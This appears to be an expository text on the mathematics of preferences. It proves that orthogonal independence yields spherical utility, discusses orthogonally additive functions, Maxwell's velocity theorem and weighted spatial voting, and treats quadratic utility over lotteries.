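A few lines of algebra show that spherical preferences satisfy orthogonal independence. It is harder to show that no other continuous preference does. Chambers and Echenique prove this by using the axiom to construct a utility function u such that u(x + y) = u(x) + u(y) whenever x and y are orthogonal. The only continuous functions with this property have the form c‖x‖² + v·x. We start with the case of three coordinates and add more later.

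### If one direction never matters

The construction works only if the person cares about changes in every direction. For example, if a voter cares about spending on schools and hospitals but is indifferent to any change in spending on roads, orthogonal independence makes her preference linear.

To see why, suppose she prefers (1, 2, 0) to (4, 0, 0). We want to show that she still prefers the first proposal if both also cut two billion from schools. The axiom does not apply directly, because the cut (−2, 0, 0) is not orthogonal to the difference between the proposals, (−3, 2, 0). But since she ignores roads, (4, 0, 6) is exactly as good to her as (4, 0, 0), so she also prefers (1, 2, 0) to (4, 0, 6). This difference, (−3, 2, −6), is orthogonal to (−2, 0, 1), so by the axiom we can add (−2, 0, 1) to both proposals, and she prefers (−1, 2, 1) to (2, 0, 7). Since she ignores roads, she also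 prefers (−1, 2, 0) to (2, 0, 0).

The same method works for any two options x and y and any shift z that leave road spending unchanged. We add z·(x − y) to the road spending in y and 1 to the road spending in z, which makes the new shift orthogonal to the new difference between the options. Her preference over schools and hospitals therefore satisfies full additivity, so it is linear by the half-space proof. If the direction she ignores is not one of the original axes, we choose new axes that include it.

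A voter who ignores roads and wants to be close to an ideal point on the other two issues therefore violates the axiom. If her utility is −(x₁² + x₂²), her indifference surfaces are cylinders. The two proposals above have utilities −5 and −16 before the cut to schools, and −5 and −4 after it, so her ranking reverses.

### One utility function for all axes

Orthogonal independence implies separability in every set of perpendicular axes, so Debreu's theorem gives an additive utility for each set of axes. We can add constants so that each term of each sum equals zero when its coordinate is zero.

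So far, each set of axes could have its own utility function. We can compare the functions for two sets that share an axis. Suppose the first set's axes are spending on schools, hospitals and roads. The second set keeps the roads axis but rotates the other two by 45 degrees, so that they measure total spending on schools and hospitals and the difference between the two. Each utility is a function of road spending plus a function of the other two coordinates. Two sums of this kind represent the same preference only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Both utilities are zero at the origin, so the constant is zero and rescaling one utility makes the two identical.

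For example, take the voter who likes the present budget. The utility we build on the original axes might be −x₁² − x₂² − x₃². The utility we build on the rotated axes might be three times that, if we used a smaller unit. We can find the factor by comparing the roads terms, −x₃² and −3x₃². After we divide the second utility by three, a single function is additive in both sets of axes.

For any two orthogonal vectors x and y, neither of them zero, at most three such rotations lead to axes that point along x and y:

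- We turn the axes about the first one until the second lies in the plane that contains x and the first axis.
- We turn the axes within that plane until one of them points along x.
- We turn the other two about x until one of them points along y.

Each rotation keeps one axis in place, so we can rescale each new utility to match the original u. After the last rotation, x and y lie on different axes. Since u is a sum over these axes too, u(x + y) = u(x) + u(y).

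Mathematicians call a function with this property orthogonally additive. Squared Euclidean length is one example, by Pythagoras' theorem. City-block length, |x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃|, is additive in the original axes but not orthogonally additive. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are orthogonal and both have city-block length 2, but their sum, (2, 0, 0), has length 2 instead of 4. The squared Euclidean lengths of the two vectors are 2 and 2, which add up to the sum's squared length of 4.

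### Solving the equation

The remaining task is to find every continuous, orthogonally additive function u. The proof follows Rätz (1985), *On orthogonally additive mappings*, and needs only two dimensions. Zero is orthogonal to itself, so u(0) = u(0) + u(0), and hence u(0) = 0.

We split u into an even part g, which has the same value at x and −x, and an odd part h, which changes sign:

g(x) = ½[u(x) + u(−x)] and h(x) = ½[u(x) − u(−x)].

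Their sum is u. Both are continuous, and both are orthogonally additive because −x and −y are orthogonal whenever x and y are.

**The even part.** If a and b have the same length, then a + b and a − b are orthogonal, because their inner product is ‖a‖² − ‖b‖² = 0. For example, (1, 2, 2) and (3, 0, 0) both have length 3. Their sum (4, 2, 2) and difference (−2, 2, 2) have inner product −8 + 4 + 4 = 0.

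Let p = ½(a + b) and q = ½(a − b), so that a = p + q and b = p − q. Since p and q are orthogonal and g is even,

g(a) = g(p) + g(q) = g(p) + g(−q) = g(b).

So g(x) depends only on the length of x, and we can write g(x) = φ(‖x‖²) for some function φ. For any s, t ≥ 0, there are orthogonal vectors x and y with squared lengths s and t. By Pythagoras' theorem, x + y has squared length s + t, so φ(s + t) = φ(s) + φ(t).

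Let c = φ(1). Since φ is additive, φ(m) = cm for every positive whole number m. Since n copies of m/n add up to m, nφ(m/n) = cm, so φ(m/n) = cm/n. Every positive number is a limit of positive fractions, so by continuity φ(s) = cs for all s ≥ 0. Hence g(x) = c‖x‖².

**The odd part.** Let a be any nonzero vector, and let λ and μ be positive numbers. Choose b orthogonal to a with ‖b‖² = λμ‖a‖². Then λa + b and μa − b are orthogonal, because

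(λa + b)·(μa − b) = λμ‖a‖² − ‖b‖² = 0.

For example, if a = (1, 0), λ = 1 and μ = 4, we can take b = (0, 2). The two vectors are then (1, 2) and (4, −2), which add up to (5, 0). They are the legs of a right triangle whose hypotenuse is (λ + μ)a and whose height above the hypotenuse is the length of b. Moslehian, in *On the stability of the orthogonal Pexiderized Cauchy equation*, calls the existence of such a b the "Thalesian property", after Thales' theorem that a triangle in a semicircle has a right angle.

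Applying orthogonal additivity to both the triangle's short sides and their components gives

h((λ + μ)a) = h(λa + b) + h(μa − b) = h(λa) + h(b) + h(μa) + h(−b).

h(b) and h(−b) cancel because h is odd, which leaves h((λ + μ)a) = h(λa) + h(μa). The argument used for φ gives h(λa) = λh(a) for every λ ≥ 0, and the same holds for negative λ because h is odd.

Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be unit vectors along the axes. The terms of x = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃ are orthogonal to each other, so h(x) = x₁h(f₁) + x₂h(f₂) + x₃h(f₃). This equals v·x, where v is the vector with entries h(f₁), h(f₂) and h(f₃). Adding the two parts gives u(x) = c‖x‖² + v·x, as required.

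The split also shows how to find the centre from a few values of u. Suppose a voter's constructed utility is as follows.

| Issue | One billion more | One billion less | Even part | Odd part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 1 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Hospitals | 3 | −5 | −1 | 4 |
| Roads | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The even parts all equal c = −1, and the odd parts give v = (2, 4, 0), so her ideal point is (1, 2, 0).

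### More coordinates and fewer

Suppose we add a fourth issue, parks. If we hold any one issue at zero, the argument above applies to the other three. No direction among those three can be one that never matters while the held issue is at zero, because by the axiom it would then never matter at all, and we have already covered that case.

Debreu's theorem gives an additive utility w₁(x₁) + w₂(x₂) + w₃(x₃) + w₄(x₄) for all four issues, again with each term zero at zero. By uniqueness, we can scale the spherical utility for schools, hospitals and roads to equal w₁ + w₂ + w₃. Then w₁, w₂ and w₃ have the form wᵢ(t) = ct² + vᵢt, with the same c. The same reasoning applies to hospitals, roads and parks. Since w₂ cannot have two different coefficients on t², w₄ must also have this form with the same c. Overlapping groups of three extend the result to any number of issues.

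The proof uses a third dimension in two places. First, separability does not guarantee an additive utility when there are only two coordinates. Second, even if every pair of perpendicular axes in a plane had an additive utility, rotating one pair into another would leave no axis fixed for comparing the utilities' scales. The solution of the equation and the argument about a direction that never matters both work in the plane.

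Chambers and Echenique state their theorem only for three or more coordinates, so it does not cover the plane. Their sketch of the geometric intuition, however, begins with a circle in the plane. As we move halfway round the circle, a point and its opposite change places, so the difference in their utility changes sign. By continuity, the difference must be zero somewhere along the way, so some pair of opposite points is equally good. We can slide any chord parallel to the diameter between these points at right angles to itself until it lies on the diameter, with its ends equally far from the centre. If those ends are equally good, then by the axiom so are the ends of the original chord. But to show that the ends on the diameter are equally good, Chambers and Echenique use a stronger form of the axiom and a result they state only for three or more dimensions.

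With one coordinate, every preference satisfies orthogonal independence. The only number orthogonal to a nonzero number is zero, so the axiom covers no nonzero shifts.

### Sundaresan's theorem

Chambers and Echenique solve the equation by citing a theorem from Sundaresan's *Orthogonality and nonlinear functionals on Banach spaces* (1972). According to Sikorska's *Orthogonalities and functional equations* (2015), A. Pinsker began this line of research in 1938 with functions on an interval. He treated the functions as vectors, with an integral as the inner product.

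Sundaresan's theorem also covers spaces whose length does not come from an inner product. It counts x as orthogonal to y if adding a multiple of y to x never gives a vector shorter than x. With ordinary length this means a right angle, and the solutions are those above. With any length that does not come from an inner product, every continuous solution is linear, with no squared term.

For example, neither city-block length nor its square is additive, even over pairs of vectors that are orthogonal in city-block geometry. In this geometry (1, 0, 0) is orthogonal to (−1, 1, 0), because the length of (1, 0, 0) + k(−1, 1, 0) is |1 − k| + |k|, which is at least 1 for every k. The two vectors have lengths 1 and 2, but their sum, (0, 1, 0), has length 1.

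Sundaresan's proof contained a small mistake. He showed that the odd part, F, doubles when its argument doubles, which gives F(2ʳx) = 2ʳF(x) for whole numbers r, but he stated this for all rational r. After a referee pointed out the mistake, Gudder and Strawther (1975) corrected it in *Orthogonally Additive and Orthogonally Increasing Functions on Vector Spaces* by showing that F also triples when its argument triples. Products of powers of 2 and 3, such as 9/8 or 256/243, come as close as we like to any positive number, so continuity gives F(ax) = aF(x) for every positive a.

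Nearly the same conclusion holds when the equation has some exceptions or is only approximately true. Kochanek and Wyrobek-Kochanek proved in *Almost Orthogonally Additive Functions* (2012) that if the equation holds for all orthogonal pairs outside a negligible set, the function agrees almost everywhere with an orthogonally additive one. Moslehian cites a result by Roman Ger and Justyna Sikorska that if u(x + y) is always within ε of u(x) + u(y) for orthogonal x and y, then u is within 16ε/3 of an orthogonally additive function. Both results apply to a utility function that we have already constructed. They do not show that someone who occasionally violates the axiom has nearly spherical preferences, because Debreu's theorem requires exact separability.

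### What continuity excludes

Some preferences satisfy orthogonal independence but are neither continuous nor spherical. Suppose a voter prefers budgets closer to the present one and breaks ties in favour of more spending on schools. Let each vector list the changes from the present budget, with school spending first. Shifting two budgets by the same vector, orthogonal to their difference, preserves the differences in their squared lengths and in their school spending, so she satisfies the axiom. But she prefers (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to (1 + 1/k, 0, 0) for every positive k, so her preference is not continuous. Like a lexicographic preference, it has no utility function.

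Requiring a utility function would not be enough to replace continuity. Rätz proved that, without continuity, the orthogonally additive functions are exactly those of the form φ(‖x‖²) + h(x), where φ and h are additive, meaning that φ(s + t) = φ(s) + φ(t) for all numbers s and t, and h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y) for all vectors x and y. An additive function of a number need not be a constant multiple of that number. For example, let φ(p + q√2) = p for all rational numbers p and q. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, lets us extend φ to all real numbers while keeping it additive.

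The preference with utility −φ(‖x‖²) satisfies orthogonal independence, because an orthogonal shift adds the same amount to both squared lengths and so changes both utilities equally. Options with squared lengths 1, 2 and 3 have utilities −1, −2 and −3, as they would for a voter whose ideal is zero. But an option with squared length 169√2 − 239, which is about 0.002, has utility 239. This option is far better than zero, although it is less than a twentieth of a unit away. Some options even closer to zero have even higher utility.

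Sikorska lists several conditions much weaker than full continuity that rule out such functions, including continuity at a single point. Rätz showed that a lower bound on an orthogonally additive function is also enough. Applied to −u, this means that if u has an upper bound, it must be c‖x‖² + v·x. So a voter with an orthogonally additive utility and a best option must have Euclidean preferences, unless she is indifferent among all options.

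### Maxwell's theorem

In 1860, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used a similar argument to find the distribution of molecular velocities in a gas. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Characterization theorems* states his theorem that a three-dimensional random vector has a normal distribution if its components along any three perpendicular axes are independent and its probability density depends only on its length.

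Independence in every set of axes is a strong requirement. Suppose a particle's velocity were equally likely to be anywhere in a cube. The components along the cube's edges would be independent, but those along the two diagonals of a face would not. If the component along one diagonal were close to its maximum, the component along the other would have to be close to zero.

When components are independent, the density p(x) is a product of one function for each axis, so its logarithm is a sum. If this holds in all axes, we can choose axes along any two orthogonal vectors, as in the proof for preferences. The function log p(x) − log p(0) is therefore orthogonally additive. If the density is continuous and never zero, it follows that

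log p(x) = log p(0) + c‖x‖² + v·x.

Here c must be negative, or the total probability would be infinite. The expression is therefore the logarithm of a normal density centred at −v/(2c), with the same variance in every direction. The condition that the density depends only on length is needed just to put the centre at zero. For a gas, Sikorska gives the density as proportional to exp(−m‖x‖²/(2kT)), where x is the velocity, m the mass of a molecule, T the absolute temperature and k Boltzmann's constant.

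Surfaces of equal density are thus spheres, like the indifference surfaces of a voter with an ideal point. Linear preferences and preferences with a worst point correspond to c ≥ 0, so they have no counterpart among probability distributions. The theorem about distributions also holds in the plane, because a probability density is a specific function and there are no separate scales to match, whereas a preference determines utility only up to an increasing transformation.

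Later theorems derive the normal distribution from weaker assumptions. Berk (1986), in *Sphericity and the Normal Law*, assumes only that two linear combinations of the components are independent in every coordinate system. Itoh, in *An Application of the Convolution Inequality for the Fisher Information*, assumes only that two independent variables are still independent after one linear transformation. For example, if two variables are independent, and their sum and difference are also independent of each other, all four are normal.

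A similar shortcut works for preferences if the additive utility is smooth. Suppose a voter's preference is separable both in the original axes and in the axes for total spending on schools and hospitals and the difference between them. Since the two sets share the roads axis, we can match their utilities as before. After cancelling the roads term, we have

u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) = r(x₁ + x₂) + s(x₁ − x₂)

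for some functions r and s. Differentiating with respect to x₁ and then x₂ gives 0 = r″(x₁ + x₂) − s″(x₁ − x₂). The sum and the difference can vary separately, so r″ and s″ must equal the same constant. Hence u₁ and u₂ are quadratic, with the same coefficient on the square. Separability in the corresponding axes for hospitals and roads does the same for u₂ and u₃. So if every coordinate is essential in all three sets of axes, separability in those three sets is enough to make the preference spherical.

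## Units of measurement and general quadratic utility

The voter who likes the present budget satisfies orthogonal independence only because we counted spending on every issue in billions. Suppose an analyst counts hospital spending in half-billions instead, so that two billion more for hospitals becomes 4. The voter and the policies stay the same, but her indifference curves for schools and hospitals change from circles, x₁² + x₂² = k, to ellipses, x₁² + x₂²/4 = k. The orthogonal changes (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) become (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0), which are not orthogonal because their inner product is 1 − 4 = −3.

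In these units she violates the axiom. She is indifferent between two billion more for schools and two billion more for hospitals, now written (2, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). Their difference is (2, −4, 0), and the vector d = (2, 1, 0) is orthogonal to it. Adding d to each gives (4, 1, 0) and (2, 5, 0), which in billions are (4, 0.5, 0) and (2, 2.5, 0). Their squared lengths in billions are 16.25 and 10.25, so she strictly prefers the second.

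Full additivity and separability do not depend on the choice of units, because adding the same z to two options is the same operation in any units, and two options that agree on a coordinate still agree however we measure it. Orthogonal independence is unaffected only by changes of coordinates that preserve right angles, such as rotating the axes or converting every coordinate from billions to millions. Requiring it to hold in all units would leave only linear utility. If we convert just the second coordinate from billions to half-billions, c‖x‖² becomes c(x₁² + x₂²/4 + x₃²), and the indifference surfaces are spheres or planes only if c is zero.

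The axiom therefore assumes a common measure across coordinates, such as money for budgets. In *The Behavioral Foundations of the Spatial Model*, Ozdemir asks more generally why anyone should expect voters to behave "in accordance with some geometric basis".

The problem arises because the options already have coordinates. The choice of distance matters much less if analysts can place voters and options wherever they like. Zeitlin and Coupette (2025), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, consider distances that raise the difference on each axis to a power p, add the results and take the p-th root. City-block distance has p = 1 and Euclidean distance has p = 2. They prove that for every p ≥ 1, any strict rankings of m options by n voters fit a map on which voters prefer closer options, as long as the map has at least min(n, m − 1) dimensions. Two voters' rankings therefore always fit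 a two-dimensional map under any of these distances.

### Weighted distance

Political scientists allow for unequal units by giving each issue a weight. In a model that Otto Davis, Melvin Hinich and Peter Ordeshook published in 1970, a voter with ideal point p prefers options with a smaller weighted squared distance. For two issues this is

a₁₁(x₁ − p₁)² + a₂₂(x₂ − p₂)² + 2a₁₂(x₁ − p₁)(x₂ − p₂).

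The weights a₁₁ and a₂₂ express the importance, or salience, of each issue. If a₁₂ is zero, the indifference curves are ellipses with axes parallel to the issue axes. Otherwise the ellipses are tilted, and the voter's preference is not separable.

Humphreys and Garry (2000), in *Thinking About Salience*, use a diagram to show that any of three options can be a voter's favourite, depending on the weights. The following numbers have the same pattern. The voter's ideal point is zero, and each option consists of changes to schools and hospitals.

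| Option | Equal weights | Hospitals count four times | Schools count four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 0) | 9 | 9 | 36 |
| B = (2, 2) | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| C = (0, 4) | 16 | 64 | 16 |

She likes B best with equal weights, A when hospitals matter more and C when schools do.

For a single voter, weights and units are interchangeable. Humphreys and Garry show that a suitable stretch of the policy space makes any one voter's preferences Euclidean, even if a₁₂ is not zero, but the same stretch can distort other voters' indifference curves. If one voter gives hospitals four times the weight of schools and another does the reverse, no choice of units makes both voters' indifference curves circular. Euclidean voters who share an ideal point rank all policies the same way, but three voters who share an ideal point and whose indifference curves are different tilted ellipses can produce a majority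 cycle.

Stoetzer and Zittlau estimated the weights from surveys of voters in the Netherlands in 1979, the United States in 2008 and Germany in 2009. They used a statistical summary of survey answers to place voters and parties on an economic axis and a liberal–conservative axis. The units of such axes have no meaning outside the statistical model, so the weights are needed to make distances on them comparable. For Dutch voters, the weighted squared distance was

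0.92s² + 0.38t² + 1.18st,

where s and t are the deviations on the two axes. This is almost exactly (0.96s + 0.62t)², so the ellipses nearly collapse into parallel lines, and the voters chose as if they cared about a single combination of the two issues. A model without the cross term gave the liberal–conservative axis a weight of zero. In the American data, such a model made that axis significantly more important than the economic one, but with the cross term the difference was no longer significant. The German estimates changed little.

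### Letting utility define orthogonality

Chambers and Echenique also consider a person or society with a utility function U, and let U determine which changes count as orthogonal, to avoid relying on a fixed notion of a right angle. They assume that U is continuous and U(0) = 0, and impose two conditions.

**Status quo independence** concerns the average gain from moving by x or by −x. It requires that

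½[U(w + x) − U(w)] + ½[U(w − x) − U(w)]

be the same for every starting point w. For example, let U(x) = −‖x‖² and x = (1, 0, 0). From zero, either move lowers utility by 1. From (3, 0, 0), one move lowers it by 7 and the other raises it by 5, so the average is again −1.

**Eventual linearity** concerns the difference D(w, x) = U(w + x) − U(w − x), which measures the marginal utility of x around w. It requires that, for any x and y, there be at least one w at which these values add up:

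D(w, x + y) = D(w, x) + D(w, y).

Their theorem is that U satisfies both conditions if and only if

U(x) = S(x, x) + g(x),

where g is linear and S is symmetric and bilinear. Symmetric means that S(x, y) = S(y, x), and bilinear means that S is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. In coordinates, S(x, y) is a sum of terms sᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ with sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ. Spherical utility, c‖x‖² + v·x, is the case in which S(x, y) = c x·y.

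Two changes x and z are U-orthogonal if S(x, z) = 0. Expanding U gives

U(x + z) = S(x, x) + 2S(x, z) + S(z, z) + g(x) + g(z) = U(x) + U(z) + 2S(x, z),

so utility is additive over x and z exactly when they are U-orthogonal. From any starting point w, adding z to both w + x and w + y changes the difference in their utility by 2S(x − y, z). This is zero if z is U-orthogonal to both x and y, so the ranking survives, as it does for ordinary right angles under orthogonal independence.

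The voter who gives hospitals extra weight has utility −(x₁² + 4x₂² + x₃²), so for her S(x, z) = −(x₁z₁ + 4x₂z₂ + x₃z₃). She is indifferent between (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). We saw that adding (1, 2, 0) to both options breaks the tie, although it is orthogonal to their difference in the ordinary sense. The vector (2, 1, 0) is U-orthogonal to the difference, because 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 × 1 = 0. Adding it gives (4, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0), which both have utility −20, so she is still indifferent.

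U-orthogonality does not depend on units. If we count hospital spending in half-billions instead of billions, the coefficient 4 falls to 1 while the hospital entries of both vectors double, so S has the same value for the same pair of policy changes. For a shopper, if x is a loaf of bread and z is a pint of milk, 2S(x, z) is the utility of having both minus the sum of their separate utilities. It is positive if the bread and milk make each other more useful, negative if one partly replaces the other, and zero if neither affects the other's value.

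### Status quo independence is enough

A short calculation shows that the theorem does not need eventual linearity. Setting w = 0 in status quo independence shows that the constant average gain is f(x) = ½[U(x) + U(−x)], the even part of U. The condition is therefore equivalent to

U(w + x) + U(w − x) = 2U(w) + 2f(x) for all w and x.

Replacing w by −w gives

U(−w + x) + U(−w − x) = 2U(−w) + 2f(x).

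Half the sum of these two equations is

f(w + x) + f(w − x) = 2f(w) + 2f(x).

This is the parallelogram equation. When f is squared length, it relates the diagonals of a parallelogram, w + x and w − x, to its sides, w and x.

Let g(x) = ½[U(x) − U(−x)] be the odd part of U. Half the difference of the two equations is

g(w + x) + g(w − x) = 2g(w).

Exchanging w and x gives g(w + x) + g(x − w) = 2g(x). Since g is odd, g(w − x) and g(x − w) cancel when we add the last two equations, which leaves g(w + x) = g(w) + g(x). Since g is also continuous, it is linear.

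To find S, we define

S(x, y) = ½[f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)],

which is symmetric. Setting w = x in the parallelogram equation gives f(2x) = 4f(x), so S(x, x) = f(x). Applying the parallelogram equation to x + y and u, and then to x and u, gives

S(x + u, y) + S(x − u, y) = ½[2f(x + y) + 2f(u) − 2f(x) − 2f(u) − 2f(y)] = 2S(x, y).

With a = x + u and b = x − u, this becomes S(a, y) + S(b, y) = 2S(½(a + b), y). Since S(0, y) = 0, setting b = 0 shows that doubling the first vector doubles S. The right-hand side is therefore S(a + b, y), so S is additive in its first vector and, by continuity, linear in it. By symmetry, S is also linear in its second vector.

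Eventual linearity then holds automatically at every w, because D(w, x) = 4S(w, x) + 2g(x) is linear in x. On its own, it is a weak condition, since every even function satisfies it at w = 0, where both sides are zero. The city-block utility −(|x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃|), for instance, satisfies eventual linearity but violates status quo independence. From zero, moving by (1, 0, 0) or (−1, 0, 0) lowers utility by 1, but from (5, 0, 0) the same two moves leave utility unchanged on average. Chambers and Echenique use eventual linearity to derive the parallelogram equation. Their theorem is correct but doesn't need this condition.

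The statistician Hilmar Drygas introduced this equation in 1987 in work on generalised inner products. He did not discuss its solutions. In *A Common Generalization of Functional Equations Characterizing Normed and Quasi-Inner-Product Spaces*, Ebanks, Kannappan and Sahoo (1992) found them all without assuming continuity. The solutions still have the form S(x, x) + g(x), but S need only be additive in each vector, and g need only be additive. In *On functional inequalities associated with Drygas functional equation*, Manar and Elqorachi (2014) proved that the equation holds exactly if |2U(w) + U(x) + U(−x) − U(w − x)| is never larger than |U(w + x)|.

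The calculation works in any number of dimensions, including one and two. The theorem about rankings needs three because its proof has to construct a utility scale, which is given here.

### Ellipsoids, hyperboloids and paraboloids

We can classify the indifference surfaces by rotating the axes. For every symmetric S there is a set of perpendicular axes in which S(x, x) is a weighted sum of squares. The signs of the weights, together with g, determine the shape of the surfaces.

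| Utility | Indifference surfaces | Possible interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −(x₁² + 4x₂² + x₃²) | Ellipsoids | A voter with an ideal budget who gives hospitals extra weight |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ | Hyperboloids | A shopper for whom each good makes the others more useful |
| x₁ − x₂² − x₃² | Paraboloids | A voter who always wants more money for herself and has ideal levels of spending on hospitals and roads |
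| −(x₁² + x₂²) | Cylinders | A voter with ideal levels for schools and hospitals who ignores roads |

If all the weights have the same sign, the indifference surfaces are ellipsoids around an ideal point or a worst point. Giving an issue four times the weight makes the ellipsoid half as wide along that axis, because a deviation half as large has the same effect on utility.

Orthogonal independence rules out the other three kinds. Yet the voter whose indifference surfaces are paraboloids seems reasonable. This voter always gains from more money and has ideal levels for two issues.

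Hyperboloids arise when some weights are positive and others negative. The shopper's utility has no squared terms, so a loaf is U-orthogonal to itself. This fits the meaning of U-orthogonality, since without milk or eggs neither a first loaf nor a second is worth anything to her. But ordinary perpendicular vectors never lie on the same line unless one of them is zero, and Mirzavaziri and Moslehian, in *A Fixed Point Approach to Stability of a Quadratic Equation*, make this one of the defining properties of an abstract orthogonality relation. The shopper's utility makes sense only for non-negative amounts. It gives (−1, −1, −1) the same value as (1, 1, 1), so owing one of each good would be as good as having one of each.

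*Projective Expected Utility* (La Mura, 2008) uses the same rotation in a theory of lotteries that allows the Allais choices. The theory represents a lottery by a vector x of length 1, whose entries are the square roots of the lottery's probabilities, and assigns it the utility S(x, x). The axes that remove the cross terms represent outcomes as the person sees them, which may differ from the prizes an experimenter lists.

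### Comparing differences in utility

Status quo independence compares the sizes of gains and losses in utility, so it is a condition on a particular utility function, not on the ranking that function represents. The functions −‖x‖² and −‖x‖ represent the same preference, but only −‖x‖² satisfies the condition. With −‖x‖, moving from the origin by (1, 0, 0) or its opposite lowers utility by 1. From (3, 0, 0), the first move lowers utility by 1 and the second raises it by 1, so the average change is zero. Choices between sure options do not generally reveal which function is right. Chambers and Echenique admit that a numerical utility function is "harder to justify and reason about" than a ranking.

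Some preferences provide a scale for differences in utility. If a voter's indifference surfaces are paraboloids, the amount of money she would accept for a change in policy measures the difference in utility. If a preference is separable with at least three essential coordinates, its additive utility provides a scale, and we could impose status quo independence on that utility. Both scales require the preference to have a special form already.

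We can also handle units using only rankings if we require orthogonal independence to hold for some unspecified choice of axes and units. With three or more coordinates, the theorem about spherical preferences then implies that preferences are either linear or have ellipsoidal indifference surfaces centred on an ideal or worst point. This excludes the other shapes in the table and makes the axiom harder to refute. With three issues, S has six coefficients to estimate, in place of the single coefficient c in a spherical utility.

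Lotteries provide a more general scale. If a person maximises expected utility, the average in status quo independence is her gain from a coin toss between w + x and w − x, compared with staying at w. The condition then has consequences for her choices. Given two starting points, w and w′, she must be indifferent between these lotteries:

- w′ with chance ½, and w + x and w − x with chance ¼ each
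- w with chance ½, and w′ + x and w′ − x with chance ¼ each

Let w = 0, w′ = (3, 0, 0) and x = (1, 0, 0). Someone who maximises the expected value of −‖x‖² gives both lotteries the value −5. Someone who maximises the expected value of −‖x‖ gives them −2 and −1.5, and so prefers the second. Yet both people rank all sure budgets the same way. The condition therefore restricts attitudes to risk as well as the shape of indifference surfaces.

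This restriction is implausible for money. Suppose a person's utility from having x dollars is x − x²/200, for x up to 100. A coin toss to win or lose $10 lowers her expected utility by 0.5, however much she has. Each dollar is worth less to her as she gets richer, so she will pay more to avoid that loss. She would pay about 55 cents to avoid the coin toss if she had $10 and about 99 cents if she had $50, whereas one would expect a richer person to worry less about a $10 bet.

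## Quadratic utility over lotteries and in social choice

A lottery's coordinates are its probabilities, and a utility function that is quadratic in them relaxes the independence axiom. Independence makes indifference curves in the probability triangle straight and parallel. A weaker axiom, betweenness, keeps them straight but lets their slopes differ. Mixture symmetry, which is weaker still, also lets them curve.

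### Betweenness

Betweenness requires that someone who is indifferent between two lotteries also be indifferent between each of them and any mixture of the two. Segal gives the usual reason, that someone who does not mind which of two lotteries she gets should not mind leaving the choice to chance. Independence implies betweenness, by the earlier argument for straight indifference curves.

The converse fails. In the weighted utility theory that the economist Soo Hong Chew published in 1983, each outcome has a weight wᵢ as well as a utility vᵢ, and the value of a lottery is

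W(p) = (w₁v₁p₁ + … + wₙvₙpₙ) / (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ).

This theory allows the Allais choices. Let prizes of 0, 100 and 500 million have utilities 0, 0.9 and 1. With equal weights, W is expected utility, which is slightly higher for B than for A and for D than for C. If the zero prize has weight 2 and the others weight 1, A has value 0.9 and B about 0.892, while C has value 0.0524 and D 0.0526, so the person chooses A and D, as Allais expected.

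In the probability triangle, the lotteries with value s lie on a straight line of slope 9 + 10s. The lines from A to B and from C to D both have slope 10. The indifference line through A is steeper, with slope 18, and the one through C is flatter, with a slope of about 9.5.

Eddie Dekel found the general form of betweenness preferences in 1986. Akita (2024), in *A Simple Proof of the Representation Theorem for Betweenness Preferences*, derives it geometrically from the indifference surfaces. For each number t between 0 and 1, take the lottery that gives the best option with probability t and the worst otherwise. By betweenness, the lotteries at least as good as this one form a convex set, and so do the lotteries that are worse. A plane therefore separates the two sets, and we can treat it as an indifference surface of some expected utility function u(·, t). The utility of a lottery p is the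 number t that solves t = u(p, t). Each indifference surface thus belongs to an expected utility preference, which can differ from surface to surface.

### Mixture symmetry

Mixture symmetry requires that if p ~ q, then αp + (1−α)q ~ (1−α)p + αq for every α between 0 and 1. Suppose a person draws a ball from an urn in which 30 per cent of the balls are red and the rest are blue. One colour gives her lottery p and the other gives her lottery q. If she is indifferent between p and q, the axiom requires her to be indifferent about which colour gives which lottery. She may still like or dislike the draw itself, so she need not be indifferent between drawing a ball and simply receiving p.

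Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991), in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, start from an apparently weaker condition. If p ~ q, then for every mixture of p and q that gives p less than half the weight, some equally good mixture gives p more than half. They prove that for continuous and monotone preferences, swapping the weights in the first mixture always gives such a second mixture, so the two conditions are equivalent.

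### Utility quadratic in probabilities

A utility is quadratic in probabilities if it has the form

V(p) = ΣᵢΣⱼ φ(xᵢ, xⱼ)pᵢpⱼ,

where x₁, …, xₙ are the outcomes and φ is a symmetric function, so that φ(x, y) = φ(y, x). If we draw twice from the lottery, independently, V(p) is the average value of φ over the two results. Linear terms need no separate place in the formula. Since probabilities sum to one, multiplying a linear term by their sum turns it into a quadratic one without changing its value.

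If φ(x, y) = ½[v(x) + v(y)], V is the expected value of v, so expected utility is a special case. If φ(x, y) = ½[v(x)w(y) + v(y)w(x)], V is the product of the expected values of v and w. When v and w are positive and differ by more than scale and an added constant, this product generally represents preferences that expected utility cannot.

Every quadratic utility satisfies mixture symmetry. Suppose p ~ q, and let t be the weight on p in a mixture of the two. The probabilities in the mixture are linear in t, so its utility is a polynomial k + bt + at² for some numbers k, b and a. The utility is the same at t = 0 and t = 1, so b = −a, and the polynomial becomes

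k − at(1−t).

Replacing t by 1 − t leaves this unchanged, so the utility is symmetric about the midpoint, as the axiom requires. If a is negative, the midpoint is the best mixture, and if a is positive, it is the worst. If a is zero, all mixtures are equally good.

The converse is not quite true, because betweenness preferences such as weighted utility also satisfy mixture symmetry. Chew and colleagues consider continuous and monotone preferences under which a mixture of two indifferent lotteries is never worse than they are. They show that such a preference satisfies mixture symmetry if and only if it obeys betweenness below some dividing lottery and has a quadratic utility above it. If mixtures are instead never better, the quadratic part is below and the betweenness part above. Either part can be missing. If no indifference surface is flat, the utility is quadratic everywhere.

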